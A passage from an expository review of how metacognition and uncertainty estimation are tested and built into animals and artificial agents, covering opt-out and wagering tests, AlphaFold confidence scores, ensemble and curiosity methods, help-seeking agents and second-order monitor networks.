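| Clear | 90% | 0.70 |
| Noisy | 50% | −0.50 |
| All trials | 70% | 0.10 |

A stimulus learner, which stores one value per stimulus, learns that answering A earns 0.10 on average. Declining earns 0, so it always answers. An evidence reader also uses its internal reading, so it answers on clear trials and declines on noisy ones. It earns 0.70 on half the trials and 0 on the other half, an average of 0.35 per trial.

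A second, harder stimulus, B, gives a clear reading on only 20% of trials. Accuracy on B is 58%, and answering it loses 0.26 points on average. The stimulus learner always declines B and never declines A, while the evidence reader declines 80% of B trials and 50% of A trials. Because both learners decline B more often than A, comparing the two stimuli can't show whether a learner uses its own evidence. To test that, we can compare clear and noisy trials of A, which only the evidence reader treats differently.

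An experimenter who can't see the internal readings can look for their effect on accuracy by removing the option to decline on some trials. Without that option, both learners are right on 70% of A trials. When they can decline, the evidence reader is right on 90% of the A trials it answers, while the stimulus learner stays at 70%. A learner that declined A trials at random would also stay at 70%.

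She has to make this comparison separately for each stimulus. If A and B are equally common and she pools them, the stimulus learner's accuracy rises from 64% when it has to answer everything to 70% when it can decline, but only because it avoids B.

A gain in accuracy on one stimulus shows that the agent uses information that varies from trial to trial. This excludes the simplest explanation, that the agent has only learned which stimuli bring little reward. It doesn't rule out every associative model, since the model of Murph's behaviour attaches its response strengths to impressions and would show the gain too. It also doesn't settle the philosophical objection that a weak belief about the stimulus could have the same effect.

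### The test on artificial agents

*Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke, 2025) describes an opt-out test given to deep reinforcement-learning agents and to vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The systems had to learn to tell two stimuli apart. They were rewarded for a correct choice and punished for an incorrect one, and they could also decline to choose. The researchers varied how similar the stimuli were and measured how this affected the rate of declining. They found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty when making risky decisions.

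The one-page published abstract does not name the learning algorithms or give the number of agents, the size of the effect or any controls. It also does not give separate results for the two classes of system. "Limited" could therefore mean a weak effect in most of the systems or a clear effect in a few.

The measure it describes is the difference between stimuli. An agent that had lost points on similar pairs during training would learn to decline them more often, just as the stimulus learner declines B. Comparing accuracy on the same pairs with and without the option to decline would be more informative, but the abstract doesn't mention such a comparison.

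The missing payoffs also matter. If an error lost as many points as a correct answer earned, an agent choosing between two alternatives would break even at 50% accuracy, which it can reach by guessing, so it would never gain by declining. A larger penalty gives it a reason to decline but can disrupt training. With the payoffs in the example above, an agent that begins by guessing loses half a point per answer on average, and it may learn to decline everything before it learns to tell the stimuli apart. An experimenter can avoid this by teaching the discrimination first and adding the option to decline later.

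### When attending to uncertainty pays

A subject that can monitor its uncertainty may have no reason to do so in a particular test. In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, Watson (2024) simulated evolution to find out when natural selection would favour metacognition in this task. Each simulated individual makes 100 decisions in its lifetime. Declining earns 1 point, while attempting earns a reward R for success and nothing for failure. The chance of success varies between decisions around a fixed mean.

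Individuals inherit two traits. Metacognition, M, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how accurately an individual estimates its current chance of success. The estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 − M. Bias, B, runs from −1 to 1 and shifts every estimate up or down by a constant amount. The individual attempts the task if R times the resulting estimate is greater than 1. Full metacognition reduces an individual's lifetime payoff by between 5 and 20 points, depending on the run. Individuals with higher total payoffs have more offspring, and small mutations alter both traits.

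Metacognition evolved when the chance of success varied widely around a mean of 0.5 and the reward was moderate. It evolved most strongly when the task was usually difficult but the reward was high. When the chance of success hardly varied, individuals mostly evolved a bias towards always attempting the task or always declining it.

We can calculate the value of good judgement from Watson's assumptions. With a mean chance of success of 0.25 and a reward of 4, always attempting the task earns an average of 1 point per decision, the same as always declining. An individual that knew its exact chance each time would earn about 1.51 points per decision at the highest variability in the model and 1.15 at the lowest. Over 100 decisions, it would gain about 51 or 15 points, before the deduction of 5 to 20 points. If the mean chance is 0.75 and varies little, attempting is almost always the right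 choice, so knowing the exact chance adds almost nothing.

An artificial agent spends no metabolic energy on monitoring its uncertainty, but training favours such monitoring only as far as it increases reward. In the example with stimulus A, the evidence reader earned 0.25 points more per trial than the stimulus learner. If only one reading in ten were noisy, the evidence reader would earn 0.63 points and the stimulus learner 0.58, so training would only slightly favour the evidence reader. If an agent didn't decline trials in such a test, that would be poor evidence that it couldn't learn to monitor itself. Experimenters should therefore calculate how much reward an agent could gain by monitoring its uncertainty before they interpret a negative result.

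Watson's model can't show that the opt-out test measures metacognition, because it is built on that assumption. Watson adds that the results would probably be the same if individuals estimated the size of the reward instead of their chance of success. The simulation shows when interpreting a noisy signal is beneficial, whether or not the signal is about the individual itself.

### Running the animal controls on an agent

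Animal researchers have developed many controls against learned avoidance, but some work less well with an artificial agent. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008) noted in *The Comparative Study of Metacognition* that many experiments had rewarded the decline response directly, which could make it attractive in its own right. Later experiments gave no reward for declining, but this makes little difference to a reinforcement-learning agent, which compares the expected payoffs of its actions and will prefer a payoff of zero to an expected loss.

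Deferred feedback is also weak against such an agent, for the reason given above, but the experimenter can better prevent learning during the test by freezing the agent's weights. If the agent has a memory, she should also hide the rewards from it, because some agents learn during training to adjust to recent rewards without further weight changes.

**Transfer to new tasks.** According to Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, monkeys that learn to monitor themselves in one kind of task generalise "at least weakly" to others. A transfer test for an artificial agent should use a new task that is difficult for a different reason from the old one. An agent that has lost points on blurred pictures may decline new ones because it has learned to avoid blur. The experimenter could test it on a memory task in which every picture is sharp and the difficulty comes from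 a delay. A general signal of weak evidence would still help the agent there, but avoiding blur would not. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, since the agent might monitor its vision but not its memory.

In a 2001 experiment, Hampton let macaques choose whether to take a memory test or decline it, and they had to choose before seeing the answer options. On some trials, he had shown them no picture to remember. Smith, Jackson and Church report that the monkeys declined the test far more often on these trials than on others with the same delay, so they weren't just responding to how long they had waited. The monkeys also took some tests after long delays and did well on them.

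An experimenter can run a more precise version of the opt-out test on an agent with a memory. She shows it a picture, waits, and then replaces the contents of its memory with those from a blank trial. The pictures, the delay and the reward history stay the same, so if the agent declines more often, the change in memory must be the cause. An agent following Carruthers's rule of taking the memory test only when a memory image is present would also decline more often. She could run a finer test by degrading the memory by different amounts and checking whether the agent declines more often as its accuracy falls.

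In the standard test, declining is an option alongside the possible answers, so an agent may choose it only because the evidence for each answer is weak. This can easily happen in a policy network, which usually computes a score for each action, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. Suppose the score for "decline" is always 1. If "left" scores 3 and "right" scores 0, the agent declines 11% of the time. If weak evidence gives both answers a score of 0.5, it declines 45% of the time. The score for declining is the same in both cases, so nothing in the network needs to represent uncertainty.

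Researchers can remove this competition by asking for a bet after each answer. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine pictures. After answering, they chose between two icons. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward if the answer was correct and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence icon always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after correct answers than after errors.

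In *Metacognition in monkeys during an oculomotor task*, Middlebrooks and Sommer (2011) trained two monkeys to make a decision with an eye movement and then place a bet. Within a few weeks, both learned to bet according to their decisions. Neither visual cues nor how quickly they had answered explained their bets.

To run this test on an agent, the experimenter would remove the stimulus after the choice and offer the bet a fixed number of steps later. The agent would need a memory to carry information from the decision to the bet. If the agent moves around a simulated room, its position could also carry information, for instance if it ends up in a different place after wavering between two objects. The experimenter should therefore return it to the same position before each bet.

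A researcher can also test what an agent does when it loses its usual confidence signal. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, monkeys bet by waiting for a reward, and their waiting times were normally unrelated to their reaction times. When the researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex, the monkeys began to rely on reaction time, although their bets still carried some information about accuracy. The equivalent experiment on an agent would silence the activations that seem to carry confidence, then check whether its bets start to follow an external cue, such as the number of steps it took to choose.

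Smith, Coutinho and colleagues (2012), in *Executive-Attentional Uncertainty Responses by Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, gave four macaques the sparse-dense task under an additional cognitive load. Hampton reports that such a load impairs metacognitive judgements more than the judgements they are about, which suggests that the two are substantially distinct. Experimenters could test an artificial agent similarly by giving it a second task that uses the same limited memory. If the agent then declined trials less appropriately but still answered accurately, declining and answering would probably depend on partly different processes. The experimenters would first have to train both responses thoroughly, since a poorly learned response might suffer more from any disturbance.

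Monkeys are susceptible to a metacognitive illusion. In an experiment by Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon that Hampton describes, they were more confident about high-contrast pictures than low-contrast ones, although contrast made no difference to their accuracy. Their confidence was therefore not based on exactly the same information as their choices. The rewards in the experiment can't easily explain the extra confidence, because betting on a high-contrast picture was no more likely to succeed.

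An experimenter could look for the same illusion in an agent by comparing its bets on two sets of pictures matched for accuracy, one with higher contrast. Larger bets on the high-contrast set would suggest that confidence and choice draw on different information. They would also show that confidence depends partly on the picture's appearance, which is a reason to doubt that it measures only the agent's own processing. The agent might have learned to bet more on high-contrast pictures because they usually came with easier questions in training. Nobody has a full record of what a monkey has seen, but the experimenter can check the agent's training data and train a second agent on pictures in which contrast and difficulty are unrelated.

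## Systems that estimate their own uncertainty

Experimenters use opt-out tests to find out whether an agent has learned any signal of its own reliability. Engineers can also build such a signal into a known place in a network. Researchers still have to establish what the signal measures and whether the system itself uses it.

### Where the estimate comes from

The simplest estimate of uncertainty comes from the network's output. A classifier converts its scores into probabilities in the same way as a policy network, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 67%, 24% and 9%. Training usually penalises the network by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer. Suppose a network can't tell apart a set of blurred pictures, 70% of which show cats and the rest dogs. Its average penalty is 0.61 if it gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30% every time, and 1.39 if it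 gives them 99% and 1%. Training therefore favours probabilities that match the actual frequencies, but only on inputs like those in training. A network trained only on these three animals must divide 100% among them even when the picture shows a teapot, and it may give nearly all of it to one.

Another source of uncertainty estimates is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different starting weights or different samples of the data. The networks tend to agree where data is plentiful but can disagree where it is scarce. To save computation, engineers often give one network several output layers, or heads, and compare those. Monte Carlo dropout uses even less computation, running a single network many times on the same input with some of its units switched off at random. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 runs with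 a dropout rate of 20%.

In reinforcement learning, an ordinary value network predicts the average return, which is the total reward still to come. A distributional network predicts the distribution of possible returns, for instance by estimating the level that the worst 10% fall below, then the worst 20%, and so on. It can distinguish a manoeuvre that always earns 5 points from one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, although both average 5.

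### Noise and ignorance

Uncertainty has two causes. Monteiro and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that results from noise or ambiguity in the data and that more data can't remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data and shrinks as the system is trained on more examples of the same kind.

Suppose a car's controller has five heads that each estimate the value of driving on. A successful crossing earns 10 points and a failed one earns nothing, so an estimate of 5 means a 50% chance of success.

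| | Five value estimates | Average | Variance from noise | Variance from ignorance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind junction, often practised | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 | 5 | 25.0 | 0.004 |
| Roundabout, never seen before | 9, 1, 8, 2, 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The variance from ignorance is the variance of the five estimates. At the roundabout, the estimates differ from their average by 4, −4, 3, −3 and 0, and the average of the squares is 10. The variance from noise is the average of the outcome variances that the five heads predict. A head with an estimate of 9 predicts a 90% chance of success, which gives a variance of 100 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 9. The five heads' variances are 9, 9, 16, 16 and 25, so the variance from noise is 15.

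Both rows have the same average, a 50% chance of success, and the same total variance of 25, so the overall chance of success is not enough to tell the junction from the roundabout. If the car trained on a thousand drives through the roundabout, the heads would converge and the variance from ignorance would fall towards zero. Another thousand drives through the blind junction would change little, because a hedge would still hide the traffic.

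Only the estimate of ignorance could count as self-knowledge, because it depends on what this particular controller has learned. A second controller with identical cameras but different training could have a high ignorance estimate at the junction and a low one at the roundabout. The noise estimate describes the risk at the junction, which would be the same for any controller with the same view and controls.

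Such a system is only a candidate, however, because its heads can disagree without any part of the system measuring the disagreement. The heads can also agree on a wrong answer, especially if they share most of their layers and training data. The system may also fail the internal-source test. A second ensemble that learned from the same drives but began with different weights would probably also disagree at the roundabout, so its disagreement might predict the first ensemble's errors about as well as the first ensemble's own. Disagreement mainly reflects gaps in a system's training, which makes it more like knowing that one has never studied a subject than like noticing a mistake in a particular answer.

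### AlphaFold: an estimate for people

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind described in detail in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It also estimates how accurately it has placed each amino acid relative to its neighbours, using a confidence score from 0 to 100 called the pLDDT.

This score is a prediction of the lDDT, which measures how closely the protein shape AlphaFold predicts matches one determined in a laboratory. The lDDT uses the distances from one amino acid to the others within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). It is the average of the percentages of these distances that AlphaFold reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, so 40%, 60%, 80% and 96% give an lDDT of 69. During training, a small part of the network learns to predict this number from AlphaFold's internal representation of the amino acid. A new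 protein has no laboratory structure to compare with, so biologists rely on the predicted lDDT.

John Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold's confidence score on 10,795 protein chains newer than any in the training data. The score had a correlation of 0.76 with actual accuracy, and chains that scored 10 points higher were on average about 10 points more accurate. AlphaFold therefore passes the tracking test, although the score leaves about 42% of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

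AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, mainly informs people's decisions. The public AlphaFold database colours each predicted shape by pLDDT, and biologists usually ignore the detailed shape of regions that score below 50. AlphaFold's own software ranks the shapes from five versions of the network by their average score, but a low score doesn't make the network spend longer on a difficult region or try another approach. BindCraft, a protein-design program that Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, repeatedly alters a sequence to improve several measures, including AlphaFold's confidence. The estimate therefore helps guide BindCraft's search, but AlphaFold still doesn't use it to control its own prediction.

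Some regions of proteins have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold tends to give these a low pLDDT. A score of 40 can therefore mean either that AlphaFold can't reliably predict the region's shape or that the region has no fixed shape.

AlphaFold can give a high confidence score (pLDDT) to a shape that a protein no longer holds after a small change to its natural sequence. A mutation in a single amino acid can destabilise a protein so much that it unfolds, but Pak and colleagues reported in 2023 that the change in pLDDT after single mutations barely correlated with the measured change in stability.

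### Exploration driven by ignorance

An agent can use its uncertainty to choose what to explore. Suppose the car in the example could also take a familiar road that all five heads value at 6. The average estimate for the roundabout is 5, so a controller that followed the average would never try it. In 2016, Ian Osband and colleagues proposed that the agent instead pick one head at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. Two of the five heads value the roundabout at 9 and 8, so the car would try it in about two episodes out of five. If it turned out badly, all the heads would lower their estimates and the car would stop going there. The disagreement among the heads causes the agent to explore, even though no part of it calculates the variance.

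Curiosity-driven agents instead earn a bonus for visiting places they don't understand. In a common version, the bonus is the size of the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next. But noise also causes errors. A television showing random static can keep such an agent watching indefinitely, because it can never learn to predict the next image. In the car example, a bonus equal to the squared error in the predicted outcome would average about 25 points at the blind junction, however often the car returned. A bonus for disagreement between the heads would be almost zero there. At the roundabout, it would be 10 points on the first visit and shrink as the heads learned. Deepak Pathak and colleagues used disagreement in this way in 2019.

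Yuri Burda and colleagues gave a well-known demonstration of curiosity in 2018. They took a network with fixed random weights and trained a second one to copy its output on every image the agent saw. The second network made larger errors on unfamiliar images, and the agent received the error as a bonus. Because the fixed network always produced the same output for the same image, the error didn't depend on chance events in the game. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very few rewards, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. More recent methods try to balance curiosity against the task. MaxInfoRL, which Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues presented in 2025, adds a bonus for information gain to the ordinary reward and adjusts the bonus's weight automatically.

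The bonus affects these agents' behaviour mostly through learning. It raises the reward for visiting unfamiliar places, and training then adjusts the policy to go there. The policy may therefore lack the representation of *unknown* that Carruthers and Williams attribute to curious animals. An experimenter could check by freezing the policy's weights and taking the agent to a place that has long been familiar. If the agent kept exploring it because doing so once earned a bonus, its behaviour would be a habit and not a response to current ignorance. Osband's agent doesn't have this problem, since its heads still disagree when the weights are frozen, and the choice of head still affects where it goes.

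### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

When a self-driving car on a public road estimates that its uncertainty is high, it should slow down, stop or hand over control, rather than head towards what it understands least, as an exploring system does.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, showed how hard it is to make an agent ask for help at the right moment. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask a second agent, trained with the coin in varying places, to choose its next action. The first agent asked whenever its action probabilities suggested uncertainty, for example when its most probable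 action had a much lower probability than was usual in training.

Help of this kind improved the agent's results across 1,000 levels. However, the agent mostly asked for help at the wall, after missing the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because the agent then received some help earlier in the level. Its action probabilities measured uncertainty about which way to move. Because it had learned to run right, a coin in an unusual place did not make it uncertain.

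The researchers then trained two policies for requesting help on the altered levels themselves. Designers couldn't do this for situations they hadn't foreseen, but it shows what information was available. One policy received the game image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the activations of the first agent's last hidden layer. It asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges.

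Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, because the agent had never needed to notice it to earn the reward. Their evidence is indirect, and a readout trained to detect the coin from each layer would be a better test. If they are right, no measure calculated from those activations could have warned the agent when it saw the coin. More generally, a system can't use its own signals to detect that something is unfamiliar if training has removed all trace of it from those signals.

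The problem extends beyond CoinRun. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control, using 19 environments drawn from grid mazes, video games and robotic tasks. Each agent had mastered its training tasks and then had to decide, at every step of an unfamiliar task, whether to act itself or let an expert act. Each step the expert took lowered the score. After training more than 2,600 decision policies, the researchers found that no method consistently beat the others and that a large gap remained between these policies and the best possible ones.

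The researchers also devised a way to simulate an agent that needs help. A fully trained agent makes few mistakes on its training tasks, so those tasks can't be used to determine which help-seeking policy will work on unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained a weaker copy on a small number of tasks and used the original agent as the expert. They then chose the policy that best divided control between the two. The method was effective, and they attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the decision policies they tried.

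Monteiro and colleagues tested an agent on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. When its uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the agent consulted a language model, which received a description of the nearby squares and the agent's preferred move. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. On 8×8 maps, the size used in training, it averaged 0.79 both alone and with the largest language model. On 4×4 maps, it averaged 0 alone and 0.95 with either of the two largest models.

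The uncertainty estimate may have contributed little to this result, although the agent seems to recognise its ignorance and get help. On the smaller maps, the agent consulted the language model at every step, so the estimate never picked out the difficult steps. The results for language models acting alone cover only maps from 6×6 to 8×8, so a large model might have solved the 4×4 maps without the agent.

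The trigger also adds the two kinds of uncertainty together, and the sum depends only on the average of the action probabilities across the 100 runs. If every run gives "up" and "right" a probability of one half each, the sum is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if half the runs are certain of "up" and the other half are certain of "right", so the agent would ask for help in either case. The runs disagree only in the second case. In the first, both routes may be equally good, and the uncertainty can't come from randomness in the game, because moves in this version have no random effects.

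### A driving agent that separates the two

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) measure noise and ignorance separately. Their agent controls the speed of a simulated car at junctions without traffic lights. It has several heads, each of which predicts a distribution of returns for every action. To measure ignorance, the system averages each head's worst predicted outcomes and calculates the variance of these averages across heads. To measure noise, it averages the heads' predictions for the action the agent is about to take, then calculates the spread among the worst outcomes.

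During training, the agent asks for help if either figure is high compared with recent values. A rule-based driver with full information about the traffic then controls the car for up to five steps, after which the agent must drive alone for at least five. The trained agent was then tested without help on junctions absent from training. It succeeded 74% of the time in fairly dense traffic, compared with 67% for an agent trained without advice. In the densest traffic, the success rates were 61% and 55%.

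An agent that received advice one step at a time did no better than one that received none, and success fell to 64% and 47% when the agent could receive advice for 75% of training. The gains are uncertain because each version had only three training runs and the results typically varied by about five points. Abouelazm and colleagues compared their agent with one that had no expert and with variants of their own method. They did not compare it with an agent that received the same amount of advice at random moments, a comparison that CoinRun shows is necessary.

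The threshold is a percentile of the agent's recent uncertainty values. If it were the 90th percentile, roughly 10% of situations would exceed it whether the agent was a beginner or an expert, as long as its uncertainty was steady. The threshold can therefore identify when the agent is most uncertain relative to its recent past, but not whether it is uncertain enough to need help.

After training, a different safeguard brakes the car to a stop when the noise figure exceeds the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. This raised success in fairly dense traffic from 74% to 76%. The estimate changes the car's next action, so the system as a whole passes the control test, although engineers wrote the rule rather than the policy learning it. But the ignorance figure doesn't affect the decision to stop. In the earlier example, a car that stopped whenever the variance from noise exceeded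 20 would stop at the familiar blind junction and drive into the unfamiliar roundabout. Abouelazm and colleagues' formula would give different numbers because it considers only the worst outcomes, but it also averages away much of the disagreement between heads.

### Looking deeper inside the network

In *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax in Discriminative Predictive Coding Networks*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether a measure that draws on every layer of a network is a better guide to errors than output probabilities, which come from the last layer. The test used predictive coding networks, an unusual kind of image classifier in which each layer also predicts the activity in the layer below. The network's energy is the total size of the errors in these predictions plus an error term at the output.

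To measure confidence, the experimenter fixes the output at one possible answer, such as "dog", lets the lower layers adjust, and records the energy. She repeats this for "cat" and the other classes. The answer with the lowest energy fits best, and the confidence is the difference between its energy and the second lowest. If the two lowest energies are 24.1 for "dog" and 24.9 for "cat", the confidence is 0.8.

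Cacioli trained a small network on pictures from ten classes and tested this energy measure on 1,280 more. Its type-2 AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.871 for the same network's output probabilities. Classifying by energy was also less accurate, at 69.9% against 78.2%. The energy measure did worse than the output probabilities in every comparison, including those in which he changed the training method or added noise while the layers adjusted. The smallest gap, 0.767 against 0.777, came from an ordinary classifier to which he had added top-down predictions after training.

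The layers hardly adjusted as they settled, and the energy fell only from 25.09 to 25.07. If the lower layers stay where they were, changing the assumed answer affects only the highest prediction, which the network compares with its last hidden layer. Training makes this prediction match the hidden layer when the answer is right. The ordinary output probabilities come from the same hidden layer, so the supposedly richer measure contains much the same information.

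Cacioli attributes the measure's lower score to prediction errors in lower layers, which vary with the assumed answer but aren't trained to track correctness. This is hard to reconcile with his formula, in which those errors barely change if the layers don't move. The lower score seems more likely to arise because similarity to one stored pattern per class is a cruder guide than an output layer trained to tell the classes apart. The result also comes from a single training run. Cacioli presents his argument as approximate, not as a proof, and excludes predictive coding networks whose layers move substantially as they settle.

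The network does not use the energy measure itself; the experimenter has to run it from outside. Cacioli also tested it only on pictures of the ten familiar classes. For unfamiliar pictures, the gap between the best answer and the runner-up may be the wrong quantity to measure. If a teapot gave energies of 60.0 for "dog" and 60.8 for "cat", the confidence would again be 0.8, the same as for the dog, even though every answer fits the teapot badly. The lowest energy might be a better sign that a picture is unfamiliar, though clutter in the picture could also raise it.

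### An agent that regulates its own learning

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, built an agent that monitors whether its learning is going well, whereas the other systems in this section estimate uncertainty about a protein, a picture or an action. The researchers use "self-doubt" as a name for an internal reliability signal and don't claim that it is a psychological state.

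The signal comes from errors in the agent's value estimates. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 10, receives a reward of 2 and now expects 7 more. The new total is 9, so the error is −1. The system calculates the variance of recent errors and compares it with a running average. If the variance is below that average, a number between 0 and 1 called meta-trust rises by 0.02. Otherwise it falls by 0.05. Meta-trust then scales the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network's weights, so updates are smaller when trust is low.

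In the main experiment, an agent learned to make a simulated two-legged robot run while the researchers added random amounts between −10 and 10 to half of its rewards. Over five training runs, the agent with meta-trust averaged a return of 61.6, with one failed run. An agent with another kind of adaptive learning rate averaged 29.5 with two failures, and an agent with neither averaged −6.3 with four. When meta-trust could fall but never recover, the average return was −43.9.

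These differences are weak evidence that self-doubt helps. The full system's returns had a standard deviation of 105, much larger than its lead over the alternatives, and its worst run was worse than that of the agent with no such control. In a separate comparison with steady noise, an agent without meta-trust did better, averaging 127.4 with one failure, while the agent with meta-trust averaged 88.5 with two. When the noise increased during training, the agent with meta-trust averaged 21.4 with one failure, and the agent without it averaged 18.6 with two. With five runs each, a difference of one failure could easily be due to chance.

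In Zhang and colleagues' system, trust rises in steps of 0.02 and falls in steps of 0.05, so it grows over time only if the variance is below its running average in more than 71% of updates. With equal steps, the threshold is 50%, so trust should recover more easily. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that trust has to fall faster than it rises, because with equal steps it collapsed and stayed low. The unequal version did score higher, 61.6 against 29.6, but if the difference is real, something other than easier recovery must explain it.

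The system uses its estimate to change how much the agent learns next, through a fixed rule that engineers wrote. The policy that moves the robot has no access to meta-trust, so the agent can't use it to act more carefully. The signal also doesn't distinguish noise from ignorance, because value errors vary more both when rewards are random and when the agent enters an unfamiliar part of the environment, where its predictions are still poor. A curious agent would earn a bonus there, whereas this one would lose trust and learn more slowly, even though it had the most to learn there.

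## Networks trained to judge another network

Zhang and colleagues' agent calculates its self-doubt with a formula that engineers chose, but a system can also learn to judge itself. One way is to add a second-order network, or monitor, which takes the task network's internal state as input and learns to predict whether the task network's answer will be right. One of the help-seeking policies in CoinRun worked like this, since its only input was the activity of the playing agent's last hidden layer.

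### Betting on an answer

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) used this design to model post-decision wagering, a test in which people bet high or low on each decision they have just made. Someone who bets well is probably aware of the knowledge behind their decisions, while someone who decides well but bets badly may lack that awareness. In blindsight, for example, people with damage to the visual cortex can distinguish stimuli that they say they don't see.

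Vargas Mazuera (2025) rebuilt these networks for a master's thesis at the Université de Montréal, *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*. His collaborators included Pasquali and Cleeremans. The task network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. A comparator subtracts the output from the input, unit by unit. The monitor receives these differences and has two output units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet.

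Suppose a stimulus sets one input unit to 0.8 and leaves the rest near 0. If the task network outputs 0.7 at the matching unit, the largest difference between input and output is about 0.1. If it outputs 0.6 at a different unit instead, the differences include about 0.8 and −0.6. The monitor can learn from examples labelled with the correct bet to bet high when the differences are small and low when they are large.

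To model blindsight, the experimenter trains the task network to detect a stimulus among patterns of faint noise, then raises the noise or dims the stimulus. The task network's strongest output may still be in the right place, but the differences no longer resemble those the monitor was trained on. The monitor can then bet wrongly even when the task network answers correctly.

The other task is artificial grammar learning. People who have studied letter strings that follow hidden rules can often tell which new strings fit, even if they can't state the rules. In Vargas Mazuera's version, the monitor trains on random strings and is then frozen. The task network trains on strings of three to eight letters from one grammar, and the test mixes strings from that grammar with strings from another. Three rounds of training represent implicit learning, and twelve represent explicit learning.

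Monitoring is unusually easy when the task network is an autoencoder. The correct output is the same as the input, so the comparator can calculate the error and pass it to the monitor, which doesn't have to estimate it. This doesn't work for a network that names the animal in a picture, because the comparator can't subtract a name from a picture to get the error.

Training the monitor also adjusts the task network's weights, so it could improve the task network's own answers. Over 500 runs of each version, the effect was small. On the blindsight task, accuracy was 96% with the monitor and 95% without it. On the grammar task, accuracy was 57% with the monitor and 54% without it after three rounds of training, and 64% with it and 63% without it after twelve.

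The bets are harder to interpret because Vargas Mazuera reports the share of correct bets rather than the type-2 AUROC. A monitor can get most bets right by always placing whichever bet is more often correct. After three rounds of grammar training, 14% of bets were correct without a trained monitor and 83% with one. These figures add up to nearly 100%, as we would expect if one version almost always bet high and the other almost always bet low. After twelve rounds they were 38% and 59%, which fits the same explanation. In blindsight, the monitor raised the share of correct bets from 50% to 86%. But the task network was right 96% of the time, so if every correct answer deserved a high bet, always betting high would have produced more correct bets.

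### From patterns to games

Vargas Mazuera then added monitors to reinforcement-learning agents. A game-playing agent has no correct output to compare with its input, so the monitor's input has to change. The system tries to reconstruct the features of the game screen from the agent's hidden layer, and the monitor receives the difference between the features and the reconstruction. This difference shows how well the hidden layer has captured the screen. It might be large on an unfamiliar screen, but it doesn't directly measure whether the next move is good.

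The correct bet also changes, because it depends on a moving average of rewards that gives the latest reward a weight of 0.45 and the previous average a weight of 0.55. A high bet is correct if the latest reward exceeds the average. If the average was 0.2, a reward of 1 raises it to 0.56 and makes a high bet correct, while a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.11 and makes a low bet correct. In a game that awards single points, the monitor therefore learns to predict whether the system has just scored a point. In Breakout, moving the paddle towards the ball is often the right decision, but it earns no points until the ball hits a brick.

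The full system also includes a cascade, which is meant to let activity in the hidden layer build up gradually. It computes the layer 50 times, each time mixing 2% of the new value with 98% of the previous one. The table gives average rewards over three runs. The first five rows are from MinAtar, a set of simplified single-agent Atari games, after a million training steps. The last four are from Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent environments, after 300,000 steps. Actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, provide an outside comparison.

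| Environment | Standard agent | Monitor only | Cascade only | Monitor and cascade | Actor-critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seaquest | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Asterix | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Breakout | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Space Invaders | 19.7 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 59.3 |
| Freeway | 29.0 | 25.0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 0.2 |
| Harvest Partnership | 29.2 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 34.5 | 24.6 |
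| Harvest Closed | 19.5 | 19.2 | 26.1 | 25.2 | 39.4 |
| Chemistry | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Territory | 57.9 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 48.5 | 102.0 |

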